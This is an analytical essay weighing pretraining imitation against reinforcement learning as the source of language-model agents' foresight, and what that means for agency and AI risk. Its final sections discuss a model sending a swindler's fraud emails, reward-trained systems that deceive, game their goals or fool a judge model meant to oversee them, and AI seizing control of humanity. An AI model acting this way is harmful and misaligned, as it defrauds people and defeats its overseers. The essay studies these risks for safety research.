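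Learning from results requires seeing them in time. In *SIMMER*, a test from June 2026, Lu, Zhang and Zhang looked at mistakes whose effects appear only later. They asked six language models to turn 100 recipes into complete lists of actions for a simulated kitchen, then ran the plans in a program that tracked the state of every object. Some mistakes, such as chopping a lettuce that was still in the fridge, stopped a plan at once. Others, such as slicing raw chicken on a board and later using the unwashed board for salad, let the plan continue.

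The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced a plan without mistakes for only 17 of the 100 recipes. Depending on the model, between 29% and 56% of plans contained a delayed failure, and many of these failures could not be fixed afterwards. The dishes were familiar, since the recipes came from public websites. The models had to add the details that recipe writers leave out, such as washing the board, probably because they expect any cook to do it.

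The models seem to have learned more about the consequences than their first plans showed. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 check its plans against a list of common problems and revise them, the share of plans with delayed failures fell from 56% to 14%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 29% to 16%. The list mentioned food safety, which hinted at what to look for. In another method, the models worked out the state of the kitchen before each action, which reduced delayed failures by up to 72%. This is run-time look-ahead in writing, and it improved the plans, unlike most of the deeper look-ahead in the four-in-a-row study. Checking and revising helped some models much less. The share of plans with delayed failures fell from 52% to 46% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 32% to 29% for Gemini 3 Flash.

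## How much of present agents' foresight comes from pretraining

The models in the kitchen test had been through post-training as well as pretraining, as have the agents that people use in 2026 to write software or operate websites. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, so an agent may choose well because of what its own actions led to in training, not because of anything a human writer foresaw. Byrnes's claim that competence comes from imitation holds for these agents only if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities they already had from pretraining.

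### Many attempts at one problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers or working code. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, then

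pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 2% chance per attempt, a model has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the models they had started from when each had one attempt per problem, but worse when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

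A made-up test with two problems shows how both can happen. Say the pretrained model solves each problem in 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but its score with 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

A model could reach some right answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was soundly reasoned. They conclude that reinforcement learning made good reasoning more frequent but added no new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, did increase the number of problems the model could solve, even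 when it was allowed many attempts.

This is good evidence about mathematics when a model gets a few hundred attempts. But 256 attempts are too few to tell whether a model lacks an ability or shows it very rarely. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Yue and colleagues also didn't test tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again, and they suggest that reinforcement learning might add more in such tasks.

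### Why one success in 256 is not competence

Suppose a model writes 256 packing lists for the party that can't fly with stove fuel, and one of them accounts for the ban. The party still has to pick that list before leaving. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a packing list can be fully checked only by taking the trip, so whoever picks the right list in advance supplies much of the foresight.

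Acting also takes many decisions in a row. If a task needs ten correct decisions and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes about 0.1% of its attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy on each decision to 95%, it completes 60%. With thirty decisions, the figures are about one in a billion and 21%. The earlier model could already make each correct decision half the time, but only the trained model is useful as an agent. So even if the individual steps came from pretraining, that doesn't show that the ability to complete whole tasks did.

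### Getting more from a model without rewarding it

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much of the benefit of reinforcement learning from pretrained models by changing only how they drew text from them. Their method aims to pick each complete answer x with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α

where p(x) is the model's own probability for the whole answer and α is 4 in the main experiments. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately.

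Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first has one continuation, with a probability of 0.4. The second has three, with probabilities of 0.2 each, so it is more likely overall, at 0.6. With α = 2, the new method gives the first beginning a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours the first. Lowering the temperature gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours the second. A program can approximate the new method without listing every possible answer. It repeatedly picks a point in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version.

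On 500 competition mathematics problems, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with sampling at a low temperature, and 74.8% with the new method. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, it scored 78.5%. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered, the pretrained model scored 57.3% with the new method, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 53.7%. The new method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

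The method chooses a beginning partly by where it leads, but it evaluates only the text that would follow. It favours continuations to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not they would work, so it wouldn't correct a mistake that most writers share.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to identify what reinforcement learning adds. They sorted the sentences in models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and for each kind found a direction in the pretrained model's internal activity that brought it out. They then had the pretrained model solve problems. Wherever it and the thinking model predicted different next tokens, they used the thinking model's activity to choose which kind of reasoning to bring out, and added the corresponding direction to the pretrained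 model's activity.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens closed an average of 76% of the gap between the pretrained and trained versions on three mathematics tests. For four distilled models, steering closed 11% of the gap. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also changes the kinds of reasoning.

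The average obscures a difference between smaller and larger models that matters for stronger agents. On the two harder tests, the method closed 83% to 107% of the gap for the two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 49% to 60% for the two largest. Perhaps the larger models learned more than timing, or perhaps a handful of directions is too crude to capture what they learned. Timing is also a substantial part of foresight, since a traveller who knows how to check an airline's rules but never thinks to do it will still arrive without fuel.

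A model may have abilities before reinforcement learning that it did not learn from human writers. Olmo 3's training data included written reasoning before post-training began, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) mentions a "reasoning stage" in the development of another base model. If such a stage uses text from models already trained with reinforcement learning, the new model learns some of the results of that training by imitation.

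### What copied routes leave out

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning could add something. It reduces planning to finding a path through a network, like a set of huts joined by one-way tracks. Each training record lists a start, a destination and the huts visited on one successful trip, so "A D A B D" records a trip from A to D through B. The task is to write a route between a start and a destination that are not paired in any record.

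The researchers assume that the model's choice of the next hut depends only on the destination and the current hut, which their tests support for the one-layer transformer they used. They prove that the best possible result of supervised training, which is imitation of the records, is

p(next | destination, current) = N(destination, current, next) / N(destination, current)

where N counts how often each combination occurs in the records. If seven out of ten walkers who were at B on their way to D went on to C, the model will go to C 70% of the time, even if there is a direct track from B to D.

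If no record shows a walker at A on the way to E, the formula doesn't apply, and training doesn't favor any answer over another. A person could join a record that leads from A to D with one that leads from D to E, but training gives the model no reason to do so, because no single record shows the whole route. This is what the researchers mean when they say that supervised training learns co-occurrence.

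Reinforcement learning starts from this imitator. The model writes a route, and a program gives it a reward R of 1 if the route is valid and 0 if it isn't. The loss for the route is

−R × log p(route)

which is zero for a failed route and the ordinary imitation loss for a successful one. So each update is the same as supervised training on the model's own successes. The advantage comes from exploration, because when the model happens on a valid route that no record contains, that route becomes training data. In the experiments, more supervised training on the original records made the model worse at new pairs of huts, while reinforcement learning made it better.

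Two features of the setup limit what we can conclude about human text. First, the records came from random walks that reached their destinations, not from planners, so a network that imitates how often the walkers made each move also imitates their detours. Planners' moves would be a better guide, but some pairs of huts would still have no record. Second, the network was tiny, and the larger language model that Abreu and colleagues tested could sometimes combine facts from different experts.

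The theory also partly supports the other side. A model can learn only from routes that it sometimes gets right, so the imitator it starts from determines where exploration can begin. The researchers also prove that this kind of training tends to reduce the variety of routes even after every training route is correct. In their experiments, the model ended up with one route per pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the model's first attempt improved but many attempts together solved fewer problems.

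It is therefore uncertain whether simply training for longer takes a model beyond its starting abilities. Yue and colleagues leave that question open, while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can do it. For Wang and colleagues, the method of reinforcement learning matters too. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step instead of making successful routes more likely. With a reward for reaching the destination and a penalty for using a track that doesn't exist, they prove that each possible next hut ends up with the score

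(1 if a track leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 if the destination can be reached from there, otherwise 0) − 1

A network with these scores has learned both the map and the routes. But developers rarely use Q-learning for language models, and a network trained with it learned almost nothing when rewarded only for complete valid routes.

### Agents that act more than once

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems. Both versions started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions. One learned from expert records of searches, and the other searched for itself and was rewarded for correct answers. The researchers then counted how many of 100 test questions of each type a model answered at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching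 per attempt.

| Type of question | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The last type includes questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the model must identify the director before searching for their nationality. On this type, reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, while imitation gained three and lost seven.

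Gaining five questions and losing one is weak evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time by chance. Such counts also change easily. After reinforcement learning that didn't include mathematics, the model gained three mathematics questions and lost three. The direct comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. On the questions with dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning answered nine that the imitator couldn't, and the reverse happened once.

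The problem that Ortega and colleagues describe may have affected the imitator, because the researchers built the expert records from annotations marking which paragraphs contained the answer. This gave the expert information about where to look that the model lacked. If the problem did affect the imitator, the result shows a weakness of these demonstrations as well as of imitation. Zhai and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning changed how the model used what it found more than what it searched for, which they describe as giving more weight to strategies the model already had.

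Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a clearer advantage from reinforcement learning. On programming, database, function-calling and navigation tasks, the trained models stayed ahead of the models they started from as the number of attempts increased. But the lead shrank when the researchers allowed fewer turns per attempt, and reversed on some tasks.

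To find out why, they put both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations and had each choose 16 actions. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, they could calculate exactly how good each action would be if the agent played perfectly afterwards. In the programming task, they ran tests on the code.

| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
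| The same, just after a deliberate mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Trained model's success rate after a mistake | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Starting model's success rate after a mistake | 38.6% | 22.9% |

So the trained model's ordinary choices were no better, and perhaps slightly worse, but it was much better at recovering from mistakes. Imitating successful demonstrators tends not to teach recovery, whereas reinforcement learning puts a model in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

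Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's behaviour was under the starting model. Its individual actions were only slightly less probable than the starting model's own. But the complete record of a successful run was typically about e²²⁸ times as probable under the trained model as under the starting one, because the small differences at each turn multiplied, as in the example with ten decisions.

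These results show that agents can get better at long tasks without getting better at planning ahead from the start. In this study, reinforcement learning made the models better at recovering from problems, and they chose more far-sighted actions once something had gone wrong. On average, though, they were no better at avoiding problems in the first place, which is a serious limitation where a mistake can't be undone. The models were small, and agents trained at a much larger scale may differ.

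### When the demonstrator is another model

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, studied a form of training that belongs to both sides of the comparison. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 1,000 planning tasks in each of three domains. A program checked every plan, and the researchers kept the shortest valid plan for each task solved. They trained the next generation of the model to imitate these plans and the reasoning that led to them, then repeated the process.

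| Domain | Tasks solved by the first model | Tasks solved by the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 52.0 | 154.0 |
| Directing Mars rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 |
| Pushing boxes through a warehouse (Sokoban) | 32.6 | 96.6 |

Each generation learns purely by imitation, but it imitates plans from an earlier model, selected by whether they work. In the block-stacking domain, training on all the plans, valid or not, raised the number solved only to 79.3 by the fifth generation, even though it used 4,017 examples instead of 356. So most of the improvement came from selecting valid plans. The researchers prove that training on valid plans is a special case of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, for the same reason as in the path-finding theory. They extend the proof to plans from earlier generations by weighting each plan according to how likely the current model is to produce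 it.

Later generations also found longer plans. The first model's block-stacking plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35. But the researchers tested the models on the same tasks that had supplied the training plans, so some of the improvement may be recall. Recall can't have been very reliable, since the fifth generation had trained on solutions to 356 block-stacking tasks and solved only 154. The first model had also been through post-training, so the experiment shows how an existing planning ability can grow but doesn't show how that ability began.

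The same process can happen without anyone intending it. People are more likely to publish a model's travel plan if it worked, and developers later collect those web pages for pretraining. A new model that imitates the pages learns from the results of trips as well as from the writers' foresight. Corrêa and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's training data was collected from the web after people had begun using GPT-3 and sharing its output. As more published text comes from models, the fact that an ability came from pretraining becomes weaker evidence that a human planner was behind it.

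### Why longer tasks do not settle it

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the agent completes in half of its attempts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but cautions that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

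This is good evidence of long-range competence, but METR tests finished agents, and developers change both pretraining and post-training from one model to the next. A simple calculation shows why the total can't reveal the source. Suppose an agent has an 8% chance per hour of work of making a mistake it doesn't recover from. Its horizon is then

log 0.5 / log 0.92 ≈ 8.3 hours

If the chance falls to 4%, the horizon rises to about 17 hours. Better pretraining could cause this by halving how often the agent makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning could cause it by teaching the agent to recover from half the mistakes that used to be fatal. The horizon is the same in both cases, but the agent has become better at avoiding mistakes only in the first.

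### An experiment that would separate the sources

A better test would vary the two sources independently. Researchers could pretrain two models on text written before language models were in common use. One would train on the full collection. For the other, they would replace passages in which people plan, warn or explain their choices with an equal amount of factual records, such as weather data and equipment tests. Copies of each model would then get no further training, learn to imitate expert records, or undergo reinforcement learning on the same tasks the experts had performed. A fourth option could be training on the results of a model's own actions without rewards, as in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*.

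The test tasks would need to include changes that neither the texts nor the training tasks covered, such as a new ban that makes the usual equipment useless. Researchers should score the first irreversible choice separately from later recovery, since Zhu and colleagues found that training can improve one without the other. Researchers should also report results from both single attempts and many attempts, to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one.

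Suppose that before reinforcement learning, the model trained on the planners' text makes a good first choice 20% of the time and the model trained without it 5%. If reinforcement learning raises them to 60% and 58%, it can replace nearly everything the planners' text contributed. If it raises them to 60% and 15%, reinforcement learning depends heavily on that text.

The experiment would be expensive. The filtering would also be imperfect, because plans contain facts and factual records reflect people's choices about what to measure. A model trained without the planners' text might fail just because it succeeds too rarely to learn from rewards. Easier practice tasks would help show whether it lacked foresight or only early successes to learn from.

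Even a clean result might not show what percentage of an agent's foresight comes from pretraining. In the second case, the best model scores 60 points. Removing the planners' text lowers its score by 45 points, and removing reinforcement learning lowers it by 40. These losses add up to 85 points, more than the model's full score, because each kind of training helps more when the model has also had the other.

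## What inherited foresight implies for claims about agency

If most of a model's foresight came from people, it is tempting to conclude that the model can't be a dangerous agent. The argument goes:

1. A system is a dangerous agent only if it can predict the consequences of its actions.
2. A language model only imitates people, so it doesn't predict the consequences of its actions.
3. Therefore a language model isn't a dangerous agent.

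Some philosophers define agency in a way that supports step 1. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), for example, proposes that the essential property of an agent is its ability to model the consequences of its possible actions. Step 2 is doubtful for models trained with reinforcement learning and for models that write out consequences before they answer. But if step 2 is true, inherited foresight is a problem for step 1.

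In a hypothetical case, a swindler works out which story will frighten people into sending money. He writes a script, other criminals copy it, and it ends up in a model's training text. If someone connects the model to an email account and prompts it with the start of the script, it can continue the script and take people's money. The model needn't have predicted anything about the victims. The script works because the swindler understood them, whether or not the sender does. A system can therefore do harm by following a plan that took foresight to make, without exercising any foresight itself, so step 1 is false as it stands.

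A model that only recalls plans is still limited when circumstances change. If the banks introduce a check that stops the payments, a swindler who understands why his script worked can change it, while a model that only recalls the script will keep sending it. This is the same failure as recommending spare stove parts to a party that can't get fuel. It is also harder for such a model to cause harm that nobody has worked out how to do, because the training text contains no plan for it.

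This is more reassuring for some harms than for others. A fraudulent message that works on one person in a thousand is still worth sending to a million people, and the model can send it before the banks react. Learned rules also apply to more situations than stored scripts do. A model that has learned the rule "people pay when they are frightened and hurried" could apply it to a situation no swindler has met, without working out the consequences.

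### What a general agent must know about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that limits how competent a system can be without a world model. It has three conditions:

- **The world.** It has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and always has at least two possible actions.
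- **The goals.** Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state, or to get a certain result on the next step.
- **The competence.** For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is the agent's failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to some other state. The theorem says that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for various goals can estimate P with an error of at most

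√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7, the failure rate is 10% and the sequences have 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.07. Even with a failure rate of 90%, the error is at most about 0.02 if the sequences have 10,001 sub-goals.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a stove lights 70% of the time in the cold, and an agent must press one of two buttons before trying it ten times. If the agent presses the left button, it succeeds if the stove lights at most k times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the stove lights more than k times. The right button is better when k is 6, with about a 65% chance of success, and the left is better when k is 7, with about 62%. A competent agent therefore switches from right to left between 6 and 7, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the stove lights about 70% of the time.

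Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such knowledge for goals it must reach immediately after its first action. This exception doesn't cover language models, even though pretraining scores them one token at a time. The theorem concerns which goals a system can achieve, and a system that repeatedly copies a far-sighted person's next step can achieve distant goals.

Whether a competent imitator meets the conditions depends on whom it imitates and how widely. If its demonstrator is competent at every goal of this kind and the imitator matches her on all of them, the theorem applies to the imitator too, because the proof doesn't depend on how an agent learned. It would apply even to an enormous table of the demonstrator's choices, since an observer could recover the probabilities from the table. The researchers claim only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not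 that the agent uses it to plan. So a system could meet the theorem's conditions through inherited foresight alone, without looking ahead at run time.

The theorem may not apply to a model that imitates ordinary people. People try to light stoves, but nobody tries to make a stove light at most seven times in ten. The proof needs only a small set of n such goals, but the agent must choose well among them. A model might plan good expeditions and still guess when it faces such a choice.

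The conditions on the world don't fit an expedition well either. A party that freezes to death can't return to an earlier state, airlines change their rules, and a language model sees only text. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions. Its result covers agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The result also covers agents that see only part of the state, but the goals still refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent can't see. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be a perfect agent without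 knowing the underlying world. This exception could matter a lot for a system that sees only text.

The theorem's competence condition may be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the condition, but the researchers could still recover the world's probabilities with a low average error. The method probably won't carry over easily to a setting as complex as a travel agency.

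The theorem implies that a model competent at nearly any long sequence of goals has learned something about how its world works. A sceptic can still deny that current models are that competent, and the many faulty plans in the kitchen test are some evidence that they aren't.

### Two standards of agency

Whether a language model counts as an agent depends on the standard used. Suppose a travel company gives a model an email account and a budget, and tells it to get four people across a plateau with enough drinking water. When a freight firm cancels the fuel shipment, the model writes to another firm.

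The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them, and if doing so adds something to a simpler description. Describing a rock as wanting to stay where it is adds nothing, because we can already predict from its weight that it will stay there. By this standard, it makes no difference how the system came to behave as it does.

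A purely pretrained model could meet Dennett's standard for agency in the travel company's case. If the prompt looks like a careful organizer's correspondence, we can predict the next email by assuming that its writer wants the party to have water. That assumption fails when the text switches to another character, so on the simulator view the agent is the character, not the network. It may also fail in new circumstances, because a model that recalls stored answers will keep arranging for a stove even if no firm will ship fuel. By Dennett's standard, the pretrained model therefore has as much agency as its inherited foresight supports, which may be plenty for routine bookings but very little after the rules change.

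The same assumption would probably predict a reinforcement-trained model's behavior for longer. Zhu and colleagues' models got much better at recovering from deliberate mistakes, so "it is trying to get across the ice" still helped predict what they did after something had gone wrong. But the goal that predicts best may not be the one the developers intended. If training rewarded the model whenever a freight firm confirmed a delivery, "it wants confirmations" might predict its emails better than "it wants the party to have water".

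Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets a standard for minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and non-agents. The standard depends on the system's history. Spam filters, translation tools and systems trained by reinforcement learning all learn to give different outputs for different inputs. But a system trained by reinforcement learning also learns to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs, so that it does well over a whole episode. Butlin argues that this kind of process gives a system goals, and that supervised learning, which only improves the response to each separate input, does not.

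Pretraining falls on the supervised side, since a model's guesses during training don't affect the text that follows. Applied to the travel company's case, the two standards give these results:

| System | Dennett's standard | Butlin's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, continuing a careful organizer's emails | An agent for as long as the organizer's goal predicts the emails | Not an agent |
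| Trained by reinforcement learning on whole bookings | An agent, probably in a wider range of situations | An agent |
| Trained only to copy the reinforcement-trained system's emails | An agent if it behaves the same way | Not an agent |

The last row shows the main difficulty with a standard based on history, which is that two systems could send identical emails and only one would be an agent. Some kinds of training are also hard to classify, such as Corrêa and colleagues' method of having models imitate earlier models' successful plans. A model trained this way should probably count as an agent on Butlin's standard, even though each round of training was supervised, because the results of the plans determined which ones the next model learned from.

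It makes no difference to someone who receives the swindler's email whether the sender meets either standard. Showing that pretrained models aren't agents in Butlin's sense therefore doesn't show that they are safe. Butlin's distinction is still useful, because training on results can produce a strategy that no person demonstrated, including one that the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

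### Whether human aims come with human plans

The woman chose spare stove parts because she wanted her party to have water. A program that searched for any way to get water might also recommend stealing another party's stove. Her list doesn't include theft because she wouldn't steal. A model that learns from lists like hers inherits her restraint along with her choices, without anyone having to write the restraint down as a rule.

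Tailcalled makes this argument about imitation in general. People's actions are useful to copy because people have already adapted them to human goals. This limits the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The thesis holds for a system that searches for whatever achieves its goal, but a system that gets its abilities by copying people also gets some of their values. Byrnes agrees about imitators. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he writes that imitators aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't.

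One problem is that people also plan harm. The swindler's script served human ends too, and a model trained on the web learns from him as well as from the woman. A prompt can bring out either. Even if only 1% of the people who write about stove pumps want to sabotage somebody else's, a strong enough clue in the prompt will make a good predictor continue as a saboteur would. So a pretrained model has learned which plans go with which aims, rather than simply absorbing the average writer's aims, and the prompt determines which it uses. This is close to the orthogonality thesis again, though only within the range of aims that people have had.

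Further training can fix a model's aims more firmly, whether those aims are good or bad. Training on insecure code made some models express a wish to harm people. Developers also train models to follow a written description of a good character. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes says he thinks this works because human text connects promises of honesty with honest behaviour. If everyone who had ever written "I'm going to be honest" had then told a lie, training a model to live up to that promise would make it lie. He infers that the further later training moves a model away from its pretrained state, the less reason there is to expect the method to work.

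Even a well-meant plan can stop serving human ends when circumstances change. A guide might tell her readers to collect dead wood around a mountain hut, which does no harm when a dozen parties a year read her page. If an assistant gives the same advice to ten thousand parties, they will strip the slope bare. The guide considered the effects of her advice at the scale of her own readership. In this example the assistant inherits her aims along with her plan, but those aims aren't enough to prevent the harm, because the assistant can't notice that the scale is different unless it looks ahead itself.

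### Cohen and Hutter's case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that gained such control and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person, and an advanced imitator should imitate people better than that. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise needs a careful argument, and they try to rebut six such arguments, which they restate in their own words.

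One argument comes from David Krueger, an AI researcher. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might interpret some of the careful choices it observes as perfect ones and start making perfect choices itself. It would then try to take control of humanity, because the best way to guarantee almost anything is to control all the available resources.

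Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to account for all its training data, so it would be odd and cumbersome for it to conclude that people usually act like people but like perfect planners in a few situations. They add that no human has ever acted optimally, if acting optimally means taking over the world first. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner who would do that.

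The scoring of pretraining supports them. Suppose that in some situation people make the best choice 99% of the time, and a predictor gives it 99.99%. Its average extra loss is

0.99 × log₂(0.99 / 0.9999) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01 / 0.0001) ≈ 0.05 bits

per choice. That is small, but training on many such choices would keep pushing the predictor back towards what people do. The chess network that Zhang and colleagues trained on weak players' games shows how far an imitator may nevertheless drift. At a low temperature it outplayed everyone it had learned from, but it was nowhere near perfect. So Krueger's argument looks weak for pure imitators, although the same experiment shows that a change in how a program uses a predictor can produce behaviour that no longer imitates anyone in particular.

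Cohen and Hutter trace another argument to a remark by Yudkowsky. If a system can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal, then the ability to do that kind of reasoning exists somewhere inside the system. In their version, this inner reasoner then discovers that the best way to reach its goals is to control people, and does so. (The remark, as they quote it, makes only the claim about the ability.)

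They reply that people's planning is decent but somewhat lazy, and that an imitator has to simulate this sort of planning rather than the sort that uses every available resource. They also reply that a planning procedure only turns a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects into a plan. If the procedure produces a plan to get computers manufactured by sending emails, no computers will be made until something sends those emails.

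These replies work well against the worry about a hidden planner with its own aims, because nothing in the imitation task would give a planner such aims or a way to act on them. They work less well against the worry that the simulated person is dangerous. In the travel company's case, software sends whatever emails the model writes, so if the model is simulating a swindler, the swindler's plan gets carried out. Cohen and Hutter would point out that a swindler can't wipe out humanity, which is the only danger they claim to have ruled out, but the sceptical argument was about danger in general.

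The simple argument also compares an imitator with one person, but a developer can run a million copies at once, each faster than any person. Each email might pass for a person's, while the combined effect is unlike anything a person has ever done. Its proponents could answer that a crowd of good imitators would behave like a crowd of people, most of whom would refuse to help with anything monstrous. But copies of one model probably share blind spots, so given the same prompt, they might all agree to the same bad idea.

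The paper's argument for safety covers only systems that developers train to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter contrast these with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They think that running a sufficiently competent agent of this kind could make human extinction likely, and they want regulators to restrict such agents without heavily burdening imitators. Developers train current agents first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so these agents don't fit clearly into either group. The argument applies to them only to the extent that the later training has left the imitation intact.

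### Byrnes's forecast about what comes after imitation

Byrnes accepts that imitators aren't ruthless by default, and he is still very pessimistic. By superintelligence he means AI that could, for instance, found and run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences without help. He thinks it will arrive in one of two ways:

- Language models go on getting their abilities mainly from imitation. In that case they will never get far beyond what people have written, and researchers will eventually build superintelligence by some other method that can.
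- Somebody finds a way to take language models themselves far beyond human text. Byrnes thinks the only way to do this is to give them the full power of choosing actions by their consequences.

He expects the first but says it hardly matters. Either way, the system chooses actions by their consequences, and unless researchers invent a new technique, he expects it to be a "ruthless sociopath" that cares about people only as a means to its goals.

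Byrnes's reason is that search finds whatever actions score well, including those that nobody would have wanted. A system whose goal is to make a person happy might drug her. A penalty for lying becomes, in effect, a penalty for getting caught. He says that researchers who worked with reinforcement learning before language models became dominant know this behaviour from experience. People are an exception, since they choose actions by their consequences but mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes credits this to evolved social instincts. He takes it as a sign that a solution for AI probably exists, and he is working on one.

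He also thinks developers will want to go beyond imitation, because he estimates a quadrillion-dollar market for AI that could invent new sciences and industries, as people have.

One reader of the post objected that indifference isn't always dangerous. The chess computer Deep Blue wouldn't have given up a pawn to save humanity, but it also wouldn't have bribed a judge, because its calculations covered only the board. The danger does depend on how much of the world a system's predictions cover. Byrnes replied that such narrow systems are possible but don't solve the problem, since somebody will eventually build a system that can run a company, and its predictions will have to cover people such as judges.

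A more serious objection is that a model could learn to choose by consequences and still keep the human aims it started with. Another reader thought this more likely than not, provided developers kept training the model in good character. Byrnes doubts it because he expects the influence of pretraining to fade as a model keeps learning. Developers could use a second, unchanging model to judge whether the first still behaves well, but he expects the first model to find ways to fool the judge if training pushes hard for the judge's approval. If training pushes only gently, he expects the model eventually to drift too far for such corrections to work.

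The agents of 2026 already draw on both imitation and reinforcement learning, whereas Byrnes's forecast treats the change as a switch from one to the other. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning changed the probability of each action only slightly, though the small changes added up over a run. Much of the original imitation could therefore survive, but the experiments measured actions, not aims. Most of Byrnes's evidence of ruthlessness comes from systems that did not start from human text. Researchers could test the forecast by giving models tasks where a lie or a theft would raise the score, and checking whether restraint declines as developers add reinforcement learning. A steady decline would support Byrnes. If restraint persisted even in models whose plans went well beyond anything people had written, he would have to explain where it came from.
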